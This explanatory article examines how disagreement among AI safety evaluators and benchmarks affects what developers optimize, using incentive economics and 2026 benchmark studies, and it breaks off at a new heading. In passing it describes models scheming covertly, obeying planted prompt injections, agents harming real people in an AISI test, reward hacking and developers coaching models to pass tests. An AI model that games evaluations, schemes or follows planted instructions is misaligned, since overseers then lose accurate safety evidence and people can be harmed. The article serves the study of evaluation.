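# How Disagreement Among Safety Evaluators Affects What AI Developers Optimize

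## Who evaluates frontier AI, and three ways their disagreement could matter

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve language models through four safety tests. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came last on InjecAgent, which measures how often a model obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, but second best on ODCV-Bench, which measures how often a model breaks legal or ethical rules under pressure to hit a target.

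Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, face many outside tests and grades that overlap and often conflict. In choosing their safety work, they might respond by doing the minimum, by working on particular scores, or by making their systems safer in ways that no single score captures. Nobody has directly measured how such disagreement affects AI developers, so the available evidence comes from economic models of people judged on several measures at once, studies of the tests themselves, the public record of how developers have reacted to outside findings, and the history of industries such as credit rating, where several outsiders judge the same firm.

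An evaluator is any outside body that tests, audits or grades a developer or its models. A metric is the procedure an evaluator uses to turn a system's behaviour, or a company's practice, into a score or a pass. A safety property is the feature the metric is meant to measure, one that matters for harm, such as refusing dangerous requests or resisting planted instructions. Much of the difficulty arises because a metric's result may not reflect the property.

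### The evaluators

Developers do most of the testing they report. They usually publish a system card with each new frontier model, describing its tests and safeguards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the body that ran it and to that body's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The remaining 166 or so average a little over two per card. The same few outside bodies appear in different developers' cards, and some of them take money from the developers whose models they help test. The rest of the funding comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. These figures cover only what the parties disclose, and developers choose which evaluations to cite in their system cards.

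Outside parties reported 92% of the 134,652 distinct scores in EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, a public database of test results. Outside measurement is plentiful, but little of it appears in the system cards that accompany releases.

Governments run some of the best-placed evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the country's science and technology department, tests new models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, often before release, and publishes some of its findings. In a recent blog post, it estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. AISI has no legal power to demand a model and depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until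 US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days. AISI has also paused its own highest-risk hacking tests, after AI agents in one test took action against real people (AI Security Institute, 2026, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*). Which evaluators test a model therefore depends partly on when it is released.

The American counterpart, called CAISI until it was renamed CAISSI in 2026, sits within the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its work as voluntary agreements with developers and tests for risks such as cyberattack, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and has published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro. Less is public about the US government's tests for American models. Rozen (2026),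 in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported in August that an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. CAISSI officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). While the metrics stay private, outsiders cannot tell whether the US government's verdict on a model agrees with another evaluator's.

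Other countries also have institutes, and some of them test models together. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) traced the roles of ten institutes in three joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated data for one exercise, but there is no documented run of its own. A joint result credited to ten institutes can reflect a single choice of metric.

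Independent testers also evaluate frontier models. METR measures how long and complex a task a model can finish unaided, Apollo Research looks for deception and covert pursuit of goals, SecureBio concentrates on biological risk, and Irregular on hacking. Their results appear in the developer's system card or in their own reports. To test anything beyond the public product, they need the developer's consent, usually through a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. That account comes partly from staff of METR and Apollo Research, who know the contracts and would gain from better ones. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, gives a compatible account in milder language. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third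 Party Assessments* (2025) describes developers as combining different kinds of outside assessment according to the model's capabilities, their in-house expertise and the risks that concern them.

Few of these engagements are audits in the sense of checking a developer's claims against a standard, with access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the lowest level.

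Academic benchmarks need no such consent, because anyone with ordinary customer access to a model can run them. Each is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Li and colleagues count 40 that test the safety of AI agents, meaning models that use tools and take actions, up from two in 2023. Their subjects vary widely. According to *ShellBench* (2026), AgentDojo has 97 tasks in settings such as banking and travel, with an attacker's instructions hidden in what the agent's tools return; OpenAgentSafety has 356 workplace tasks with benign or malicious users; and OS-Harm has 150 desktop tasks and tests for harmful mistakes as well as misuse. Results appear in papers, on public leaderboards and in system cards. Where the tasks are public, the developer can run them as often as it likes before release.

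Public scorecards grade companies rather than models. For the AI Safety Index, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a panel of experts gives developers letter grades. SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates how developers manage risk. Such raters work mostly from published policies, sometimes send companies a questionnaire, and post the grades on their own sites. Two newer arrangements are beginning to join these: private evaluators licensed by government, called independent verification organizations, and evaluators who work inside a developer.

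### Why their verdicts differ

Evaluators diverge when they reach different verdicts on the same system or company. Sometimes they are measuring different properties. Llama 4 Maverick's two results are of this kind, since obeying a planted instruction and breaking a rule to hit a target are different failures, and a model can be prone to one and not the other. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) makes the point about agent benchmarks in general: they target different behaviours, so disagreement does not make any of them invalid. It becomes a problem when somebody reports one score as the model's safety. (Li and colleagues also found Grok 4.20 least safe on AgentHarm, which tests compliance with harmful requests, and safest on AgentDojo, but three leading models failed every AgentDojo case in that comparison, which is surprising enough to call for caution.)

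Evaluators can also agree on the property but measure it differently. One of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues survey tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals against the wishes of a model's overseers. Removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. If one evaluator included that tool and another didn't, they would seem to be describing different models. Changing the scorer, meaning the judge, its instructions and its threshold, can have a similar effect. On ODCV-Bench, a panel of judge models rates the severity of each violation, and ratings of 1 or 2 are left out of the headline rate. An evaluator who counted these minor violations would publish a higher rate from the same transcripts.

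This kind of divergence is common, and its cause is hard to identify from outside. EvalEval puts the divergence between different parties' reports at 21%. It also finds that 78% of results omit at least one detail of the set-up, most often the output length limit or the settings that control how the model picks its words. Evaluators omit some details deliberately. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises them to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

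The last source of divergence is weighting, and here evaluators can agree about every underlying fact. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, use a simple notation in their simulation of the evaluation market. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be a model's true level on each of several dimensions, and w₁, w₂ and so on the weight that a benchmark gives to each. Apart from random error, the benchmark's score is

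s = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Suppose model A scores 0.9 for refusing dangerous requests and 0.5 for resisting planted instructions, while model B scores 0.6 and 0.8. An evaluator that weights refusal at 70% and resistance at 30% gives A an overall score of 0.78 and B 0.66. An evaluator that swaps those weights ranks B first, with 0.74 to A's 0.62, even though the underlying measurements are the same.

Severity raises the same issue. A metric that counts all failures equally will rank an agent that sends ten needless notifications as less safe than one that makes one $10,000 transfer to the wrong account. Only two of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' survey weight harm by severity.

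### What a developer might do

One possible response is minimum compliance, which can mean two things. Suppose one evaluator requires safeguards against biological misuse and hacking, while another requires safeguards against biological misuse and resistance to planted instructions. A developer might do only the work on biological misuse, which both require. It would then fall short of a full pass from either evaluator, so this makes sense only where nobody insists on one. Or the developer might meet all the requirements of whichever evaluator is easier to satisfy. This earns a full pass, but the developer has to be free to choose its evaluator.

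An observer could tell these responses apart. A developer that works only on what the evaluators' requirements have in common would stop improving properties that only one evaluator tests. A developer that follows the most lenient acceptable evaluator would improve the properties on that evaluator's list, commission or cite that evaluator repeatedly, and say little about stricter ones. In either case, scores would tend to cluster just above the pass mark, and the developer would do little further work after reaching it.

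Gaming means raising a score without a matching improvement in the property it is supposed to measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it stands for once people work to raise it. A benchmark samples a few dozen or a few hundred of the many situations a model will meet. Performance on that sample is some evidence about the rest until a developer trains for it, after which the score can rise while behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

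A simulation by Dave and colleagues shows that a gap between scores and what users get can open without any intention to deceive. The gap opens when benchmarks weight the dimensions differently from users and developers learn that work aimed at the benchmark raises scores faster than work aimed at users. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses. The sign of gaming is a score that rises on the familiar test but stays flat on a new test of the same property.

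Robust improvement is a gain in a safety property that also shows up on tests the developer did not prepare for. Evidence of it would include better results on new tasks from an evaluator with a different scorer, and ideally fewer incidents in actual use. The comparison is weaker if the evaluators use the same scorer, because a model that has learned to get high marks from that scorer will do well on any test that uses it.

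In practice, these signs are harder to interpret. A model can score well on safety because it is too incompetent to carry out an attack, which Li and colleagues discuss as "security by incompetence", and 24 of the 40 benchmarks they survey report safety without measuring usefulness. A higher score on a fresh test might therefore mean only that the model has become more reluctant to do anything. One developer can also do robust work on one property, game the tests for a second and do the bare minimum on a third, all at the same time.

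Finally, much depends on how the separate verdicts count. A regulator or customer might require the developer to satisfy every evaluator, so that the worst result decides. The best result might count instead if the developer needs only one favourable verdict and can choose which to show. Or someone might add the results up, as an index does. Llama 4 Maverick resisted 58% of the attacks on InjecAgent and stayed within the rules in 84% of its ODCV-Bench runs. If the two percentages were comparable, which is a generous assumption, the model would score 58 by its worst result, 84 by its best and 71 on a plain average. To raise the worst result, the developer would have to improve the model's resistance to planted instructions, which InjecAgent tests. Progress on either test would raise the average, so a developer who cared about the average would start with whichever test was easier to improve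 on.

The rule also changes the minimum a developer must do. A developer can follow the most lenient evaluator only if one good verdict is enough. If it must satisfy every evaluator, it has to meet the strictest demand on each property, which may require much more. Frontier developers probably face a mixture of the two. A poor result from AISI cannot by itself legally block a release, but a large customer could still ask for a clean result from every evaluator it trusts.

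## What economic models predict when several metrics count

The standard economic model of someone judged on several measures comes from a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. The model has a principal, such as an employer, and an agent, such as a worker. One of their examples is a schoolteacher whose pay depends on students' test results.

### Effort follows measurement

The agent chooses how much effort to give each of several tasks. The principal cannot see effort, only a noisy measure of the results on some tasks, and pays a fixed sum plus a piece rate for each measured result. The agent works at each task until the extra pay is only just worth the extra effort. Effort on one task makes effort on the others harder, if only because time is limited, so a higher rate for one task draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid for test results will drill for the test and neglect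 what it leaves out, such as curiosity.

A principal who cannot measure an important task at all may do best to pay little or nothing for the measurable ones and rely on the effort the agent makes anyway. Noise in the measurements also weakens the case for incentive pay, because an agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for income that depends partly on luck.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, put an AI developer in the agent's place. The principal is now a benchmark designer who chooses a weight v for each test item, and the developer responds by spending money on training. For a single item, the weight that does society the most good is

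v = w × x / (x + ρσ)

where w is the value to society of doing better on the item, x is how readily spending improves it, σ is the noise in the result and ρ is the developer's dislike of risk. If ρσ equals x, the item should get half the weight that its value alone would suggest. If the noise then triples, it should get a quarter.

Haupt and colleagues also estimated, on small open models, which kind of training improves each item of a capability test suite most cheaply. For half of the items it was supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on worked answers. For only 14% was it pretraining, the long first phase on general text. A plain average of the items would therefore push developers towards whatever fine-tuning can fix. (Their measure of social value is what workers want from AI, which they acknowledge leaves out safety.)

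Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use the 1991 model differently. Their principal is the designer of an AI system and their agent is the trained model itself, which has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several properties. The evaluation covers some of those properties and misses at least one. How much the agent cares about a property is its effective weight:

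- λr + (1 − λ)w, if the evaluation measures the property
- (1 − λ)w, if it does not

Here w is the property's true importance and r is the reward the evaluation gives it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour.

The proof uses the ratio of each property's effective weight to its true weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for every unmeasured property and higher for every measured one, because r is positive. With a fixed budget, the higher relative weight on measured properties draws effort away from unmeasured ones, which get less than they should. Adding evaluators leaves fewer properties unmeasured, but the result holds as long as any remain.

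### A worked example with two evaluators

This example uses Wang and Huang's formula, but the scenario and numbers were invented for this reference. Four safety properties matter equally, so w = 1 for each, and λ is 0.8. A developer has a budget of 1 to divide among them, and effort e on a property produces 2√e of it, so returns diminish. The developer's best plan is to give each property a share proportional to the square of its effective weight. An even split would produce 1 of each property, for a true value of 4, the highest the budget allows.

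Suppose a single evaluator scores properties 1 and 2 and attaches a reward of 2 to each. Each then has an effective weight of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, while properties 3 and 4 each have 0.2. The squares of these weights are 3.24, 3.24, 0.04 and 0.04, so almost the whole budget goes to properties 1 and 2, and the true value falls to 3.12.

Now suppose there are two evaluators. One scores properties 1 and 2, and the other scores properties 2 and 3. Each attaches a reward of 1 to each property it scores, so the total reward is still 4. The effective weights become 1, 1.8, 1 and 0.2, and the true value rises to 3.48. The last three rows of the table cover cases where only one of the two results counts and carries the full reward of 2 per property.

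| Arrangement | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.00 |
| One evaluator | 49% | 49% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.12 |
| Two evaluators, both results count | 19% | 61% | 19% | 0.8% | 3.48 |
| Two evaluators, the better result counts | 49% | 49% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.12 |
| Two evaluators, the worse result counts | 19% | 61% | 19% | 0.8% | 3.48 |
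| Two evaluators, a coin toss after the work decides | 19% | 61% | 19% | 0.8% | 3.48 |

When the better result counts, the developer picks one evaluator in advance and ignores the other, so having two evaluators adds nothing. The developer could equally pick the second, in which case properties 2 and 3 would get the 49%. If the counted result carried a reward of only 1 per property, the value would be 3.33, simply because outside scores would matter less relative to the developer's own concern.

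The value rises to 3.48 only because the second evaluator scores something the first does not. It would have stayed at 3.12 if both had scored properties 1 and 2, and reached 4 if they had divided the four properties between them without overlap. The overlap draws 61% of the budget into property 2, where the same work earns credit twice.

The example also shows a slip in one of Wang and Huang's secondary results. They state that, when all properties respond to effort in the same way, a measured property gets too much effort whenever its reward exceeds its true importance. But if the reward on property 1 rises from 1 to 1.2 in the two-evaluator case, its share of the budget is still 24%, below the ideal 25%, because the incentive to work on property 2 is stronger. Whether a property gets too much effort depends on its weight relative to the others. Their main result does not depend on the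 erroneous claim.

### From a trained model to a company

A company meets the proof's conditions because it has limited staff and computing power, faces diminishing returns and responds to outside scores to some degree. But training pushes a model towards whatever earns reward, while a company's managers decide how much a score matters to them. Wang and Huang propose to estimate λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. This is feasible for a model, but nobody has done it for a developer.

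A bigger problem is that Wang and Huang's agent always spends its whole budget, so evaluation can only misdirect effort, and an agent that ignored every evaluator would reach the ideal. A developer can instead spend the money on an earlier release. Suppose, in the same example, that each unit of effort costs the developer 1 and there is no fixed budget. With no evaluators, the developer is motivated only by its own concern, which has a weight of 0.2, and it spends 0.16 to produce a true value of 1.6. One evaluator raises spending to 6.56 and value to 8. With two evaluators who both count, the developer produces the same 8 for 5.28, though an even split of effort could have produced it for 4. On these numbers, evaluation mainly changes how much safety work gets done, and disagreement among evaluators makes that work less lopsided.

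The formula also assumes that the developer cares about each property in proportion to its true importance. But a company answers to customers, courts and its own staff, who may care a great deal about a failure that embarrasses the company and very little about one that harms strangers. A property that no evaluator tests and no customer notices could get even less effort than the model implies. But work on one property often helps another. Wang and Huang allow for unmeasured properties to benefit this way, which weakens their result but doesn't overturn it.

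A developer can also try to change the test. In *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), firms can spend effort on shifting a benchmark's weights towards their own strengths. The return on that effort grows with the stakes and with how open the design process is to influence. So the percentages in Wang and Huang's result do not carry over to companies, but the direction probably does, since companies will tend to put less work into what nobody measures.

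### Pass marks

The evaluators described so far reward every extra point, but many real assessments end in a pass or a fail. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) models how people respond to such assessments, with college admissions and insurance as motivating examples. Suppose passing adds 1 to a person's payoff and each unit of improvement subtracts c. Anyone less than 1/c below the pass mark improves just enough to reach it, and nobody else changes.

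Suppose the pass mark is 0.8, passing is worth 1, and each unit of improvement costs 2. A developer at 0.5 pays 0.6 to reach 0.8 and stops there. A developer at 0.2 does nothing, because reaching the mark would cost 1.2. A developer at 0.9 also does nothing, because it already passes.

If a second evaluator sets its mark for the same property at 0.7 and either pass is enough, the developer at 0.5 now stops at 0.7. If it needs both passes, it continues to 0.8. However, requiring both would lead a developer at 0.25 to make no improvement, because reaching 0.8 would cost 1.1 and a pass is worth only 1. If either pass were enough, it would improve to 0.7 at a cost of 0.9. A regulator that can keep a failing model off the market reduces this problem by making a pass worth far more than 1, but voluntary evaluators lack that power.

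Minimum compliance also requires that the developer have another use for its money. In the four-property example with a fixed safety budget, a modest pass mark on properties 1 and 2 would work better than a score. The developer could pass by splitting its budget evenly, would gain nothing by favoring those two properties, and would reach the ideal value of 4.

Adding an evaluator can reduce real safety work if a developer needs only one pass. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) studies a decision-maker who accepts anyone who meets any one of several criteria, such as a school with several routes to a diploma. Each agent takes the route that requires the least effort, whether or not it involves real improvement. If a strict evaluator requires five units of effort on real safety work, and a new evaluator will pass the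 developer for three units of effort on cosmetic changes, the developer abandons the real work.

### Evaluators who act separately

Evaluators set their rewards separately, not jointly as the worked example assumed. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston named this situation common agency in a 1986 paper about several principals who each offer the same agent a reward without coordinating. They showed that the principals obtain the agent's resulting behavior at the lowest possible cost, but that this behavior is generally not what they would have chosen together.

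Avinash Dixit later extended this to several tasks. He found that k separate principals create the same incentives as a single principal whose agent is k times as risk-averse. In the single-item formula above, ρσ becomes kρσ. When ρσ equals x, one principal who cares about the result passes on half of its value as an incentive. Two principals together pass on a third, and five together pass on a sixth.

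The incentive weakens because each principal's offer partly undoes the others'. Suppose the first principal values the agent's result at 1 per unit and the second does not care about it. Alone, the first would pay the agent 1/2 per unit. With both present, the first pays 2/3 per unit, while the second pays the agent a fixed fee and charges it 1/3 per unit, which insures the agent against a bad result. The agent's net incentive is therefore only 1/3 per unit.

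AI evaluators rarely pay or charge developers according to their results, so this mechanism fits customers, insurers and regulators better. Evaluators' scores can still cancel out more simply, for example if one evaluator gives credit for every refusal and another deducts marks for refusing harmless requests. A developer who cares equally about both scores then has no net incentive either way on borderline requests and falls back on its own judgement. That may not be bad, since a model that refused everything would be useless.

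### Rival developers

Developers also respond to one another, because many tests rank them. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models a benchmark designer and competing developers. Each developer has an AI model of some underlying quality and can spend resources on training aimed only at the benchmark to raise its score. Rewards depend only on rank.

They prove that, in general, this game has no stable outcome (strictly, no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium). Suppose two developers have models of nearly equal quality. The one behind spends just enough to overtake, and the other spends more to regain the lead. Eventually one stops spending. The leader can then cut its own spending, which makes overtaking cheap again. Where a stable outcome does exist, it ranks the models by true quality.

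The proposed remedy is "tune-before-test", in which the benchmark designer trains every model on the same small set of task examples before scoring it. Further training on the benchmark then gains a developer very little. In a case study of one benchmark, after 3,000 steps of this training, a developer would need at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. The remedy would suit safety tests poorly because they are usually meant to measure how a model behaves as released, and the extra training changes that behavior. It also requires access that developers of closed models may not grant.

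How an evaluator combines results affects which weaknesses developers fix. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies win rate, the share of comparisons in which users choose a model's answer. It shows that rewarding win rate can push developers to make similar models, even though users who can pick a model for each task would gain more from specialized ones. The paper's alternative, weighted win rate, multiplies the chance of being chosen by the quality of the answer.

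An invented example using the choice model shows how win rate and weighted win rate reward different improvements. An AI model has a quality score of 3 against its only rival's 1 on one task, and both score 1 on another. Raising the model's quality by half a point increases its win rate by 4 percentage points on the first task and 12 on the second, so a developer maximizing win rate will work on the second. The same improvement adds 0.59 to the weighted win rate on the first task and 0.43 on the second, so a developer maximizing that metric will work on the first, where its model already leads.

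For safety, the preference for specialists may well be backwards. Specialists suit users, who can pick the best model for a task such as coding, but attackers will pick the model with the weakest safeguards. When misuse is the concern, a rule that makes developers fix their relative weaknesses is better, even if it makes the models more alike.

Such convergence is not automatic. In the model of Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, developers with similar technology end up with similar strengths under a shared test, while those who find different things cheap to improve may specialise. (They also list earlier work on rigging leaderboards directly, by manipulating votes or choosing which models to enter.)

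### Hidden and random criteria

An evaluator can keep its weights secret. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer studied this in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, an agent has two tasks, and only the agent knows which is easier. The agent neglects the harder task if it knows how the principal will weight the two, but hedges by working on both if it does not know which will count for more.

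Opacity makes the agent's reward riskier, because good work might count for little. The principal then has to pay more or accept less effort. Opacity is therefore most useful where balance matters a great deal and the agent would otherwise exploit its inside knowledge. Where the work is easy to measure and hard to game, opacity mostly discourages effort. The agent in this model hedges because it dislikes risk, but in the four-property example diminishing returns are enough to cause hedging, which is why a coin toss between evaluators does as well as counting both.

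*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, applies the idea to AI benchmarks. In their model, the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter, and the developer may know others. A fixed, published test gives the developer no reason to prepare for anything outside it. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a private pool, the developer has reason to work on everything it thinks the pool might contain, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

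The resulting shortfall in social value is provably at most 4B times the distance between what the developer expects in the test and what matters to society. That distance runs from 0 to 1, and B is the largest possible difference between any two models on any one task. Since the shortfall can never exceed B anyway, the bound is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. That requires the developer to be fairly well informed about what matters and to believe that the evaluator is too.

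Repeated testing weakens this protection. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tasks and the evaluator uses 20 per round. Even if the developer starts with exactly the right expectations, it learns from each round what the evaluator tends to ask, and by the 17th round the theorem no longer guarantees any protection. Using fewer tasks per round would slow this learning but make each score noisier. Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep adding new kinds of task, because new questions of the old kinds reveal the same pattern.

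Hidden weights can also leak to developers who pay a benchmark's maker. In their simulation, Dave and colleagues assume that paying moves a developer's first guess at the weights 70% of the way to the true values. If only paying developers can guess the criteria, secrecy puts the others at a disadvantage.

### Independent checks and shared blind spots

If each evaluator misses some gaming, several together should miss less. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, turns this into a bound, in a paper about personal AI agents that report on their own work. If each of K checks catches a false claim with probability s, independently of the others, and being caught even once makes the lie unprofitable, then the share of claims that are false can be at most

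(1 − s)^K

Three checks that each catch half of all false claims leave at most 12.5%. Five leave about 3%.

These predictions depend on the checks being independent. Suppose that a fifth of false claims fall into a blind spot shared by all the checks, while each check still catches half of false claims overall. Three checks then let through 24% of false claims and five let through 21%, and adding more cannot bring the figure below 20%. The outcome is worse if the developer knows about the blind spot, because it can make all of its false claims there.

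The bound also depends on what happens after a check fails. If the developer can publish whichever result it likes, a false claim has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one favourable result from three checks that each catch half of false claims. Rejecting a claim after a single failure creates a different problem, because Su's formula leaves out false alarms. If each of five checks wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, together they will flag about 23% of them.

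Shared blind spots change where a developer puts its effort. In a further variation on the worked example, the developer has a fifth use for its budget of 1, coaching, which raises a score at the same rate as real work but makes nothing safer. With a single evaluator, coaching takes 28% of the budget and true value drops to 2.65. With two evaluators who both count and who each require separate coaching, it takes 20% and true value is 3.12. If the same trick works on both evaluators, perhaps because they use the same judge model, coaching takes 33% and true value is 2.86. The second evaluator still helps in that case because it covers a new property, but it also makes coaching more attractive than it was with one evaluator.

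A similar point holds for a developer that simply releases whichever version of a model scores highest. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a metric as the true goal plus an error. If both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, choosing ever higher scores keeps improving the goal, even as the score becomes a poor guide to differences among the top candidates. With a variance of 4 for the goal and 2 for an unrelated error, each extra point of score at the top brings about two-thirds of a point of real improvement. Averaging two metrics with independent errors would raise that to 0.8, by the same formula, and averaging two that share their errors would change nothing. (They leave the combining of metrics to future work.)

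Averages are less reassuring if the error is occasionally enormous. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which huge errors coincide with poor true quality, so optimizing for the highest score drives the true goal towards its minimum. Whether safety metrics have errors of this kind is an empirical question.

### When each response pays

Meeting only the minimum is a developer's best choice when the reward stops increasing at a threshold and the developer has a better use for the money. The models less readily predict that a developer will work only on what all evaluators require. In the worked example, the developer spends 61% of its budget on a shared property, but diminishing returns lead it to keep working on the others. It would drop them only if each additional unit of effort on the shared property were as productive as the first.

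A developer benefits from gaming a safety evaluation when it knows the criteria well enough to target them and can raise its score with less effort by coaching the model for the test than by making it safer. Disagreement among evaluators makes gaming harder only if each test has to be gamed in a different way.

Robust improvement is possible only if evaluators cover different properties, or make different mistakes about the same one, and the developer cannot discard results it dislikes. It is more likely when work on one property improves others and when the developer cannot predict what the next test will contain. Scores must also be consistent enough that good work usually raises them, or a risk-averse developer will do less of that work.

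## How far AI safety evaluations disagree

Two safety scores may differ because the tests measure different things, or only by chance. A developer learns nothing from a chance difference and may waste money responding to it. Several studies from 2026 help to tell these cases apart because their authors ran the same AI models through many safety tests. None of the studies observed how developers used the results, so any conclusions about developers' choices are inferred from what the scores would reward.

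### Twelve models on four tests

Li and colleagues, whose comparison put Llama 4 Maverick near the top of one test and at the bottom of another, measured the overall agreement among their four tests with a statistic called Kendall's W. To compute it, rank the models on each test and add up each model's ranks. If the tests agree, the totals spread widely, because some models rank high everywhere and others rank low. If the tests disagree, the totals bunch together. For m tests and n models,

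W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. W is 1 when all the tests produce the same ranking and 0 when every model ends up with the same total. Random rankings average 1/m, which is 0.25 for four tests.

For the 11 models with complete results, Kendall's W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the four rankings are essentially unrelated.

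That conclusion probably rests on a column of results that is reversed. According to the AgentDojo column, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed every planted instruction. Yet none of them obeyed any of the 50 on InjecAgent, which tests the same weakness. Other results also make a 100% failure rate hard to believe. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the test published by the UK's AISI, lists attack success rates of 31.4% against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 8.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded on at most 2.2% of first attempts against newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

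The likely cause is that Li and colleagues misread a definition. They computed the attackers' success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. But in the original design, the security check is positive when the attacker reaches its goal, so one minus that score is the share of attacks that failed. The Inspect Evals documentation makes this mistake easy, because it defines security both as avoiding the attacker's goal and as the attack success rate. Li and colleagues defend the scores of 100% by noting that models rank similarly across AgentDojo's settings, such as banking and travel, but the rankings would be just as consistent after inverting every score.

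Reversing the column moves Grok 4.20 from safest to least safe on AgentDojo. It then ranks as the least safe of the 11 models on all four tests, although its rank on InjecAgent rests on one failure in 50. W, recalculated from the rounded scores, is about 0.15 with the column as printed and about 0.45 with it reversed. Much of the 0.45 comes from Grok. Without Grok, the ten remaining models all have perfect scores on InjecAgent, so that test can't rank them. W for the other three tests is 0.46, compared with an average of 0.33 for random rankings, but ten models are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

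The study is therefore weak evidence on whether safety evaluations generally agree or disagree, but some of its individual contrasts are much firmer. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the rules in 45% of its ODCV-Bench runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 12%, with margins of error that do not come close to overlapping, though the two models did equally well on InjecAgent. Google could learn from this that its model resists planted instructions on InjecAgent but breaks rules to meet a target, which a developer would miss by looking only at the injection test.

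### Differences that come from chance

Comparing only a few models can also produce a pattern where there is none. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they are unsafe. Among seven models, those that completed less of AgentHarm's harmful tasks tended to be worse at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. The rank correlation of −0.64 looked like a trade-off between caution and accuracy, but with 18 models it was +0.02.

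To see how easily this happens, they drew random sets of seven models from the 18. A quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the correlation across all 18 models is fragile. Leaving out one company's models moves it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the company. A developer that had seen the early result, which was based on only seven models, might have held back on training its model to refuse harmful tasks for fear of making it paranoid.

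David Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six leading models through four tests, covering bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and scored more than 60,000 answers. He then estimated G, which is roughly the share of the variation in models' combined scores that reflects consistent differences between the models rather than the particular tests and conditions. The estimate was 0.251, which would make a combined score nearly useless for comparing models. But the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, and a value near the top would make the score quite good. The interval is wide despite the number of answers because there were only six models and four tests. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, cite Gringras as reporting near-zero generalizability, which is a stronger claim than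 that interval supports.

The same set of results can contain both chance differences and real ones. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes contests in which one AI model tries over several turns to hijack an agent run by another. Opus 4.6 lost 25 of its 315 contests and GPT-5.4 lost 30, a difference that chance easily explains. Some individual scenarios showed much larger differences. Where the agent had to protect a secret, Opus 4.6 lost 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 lost 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3. Where the attacker forged a change to a reviewer's score for a scientific paper, Gemini lost 26 of 60 and the other two lost one in total. Both contrasts appeared in a smaller first run and again in the repeat.

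A developer who saw only the overall figures would have no reason to prefer one model's safeguards to the other's. The scenario results show specific problems for Anthropic and Google to work on, which differ between the two companies, but this information is lost when evaluators publish only an average.

### Tests that share a name

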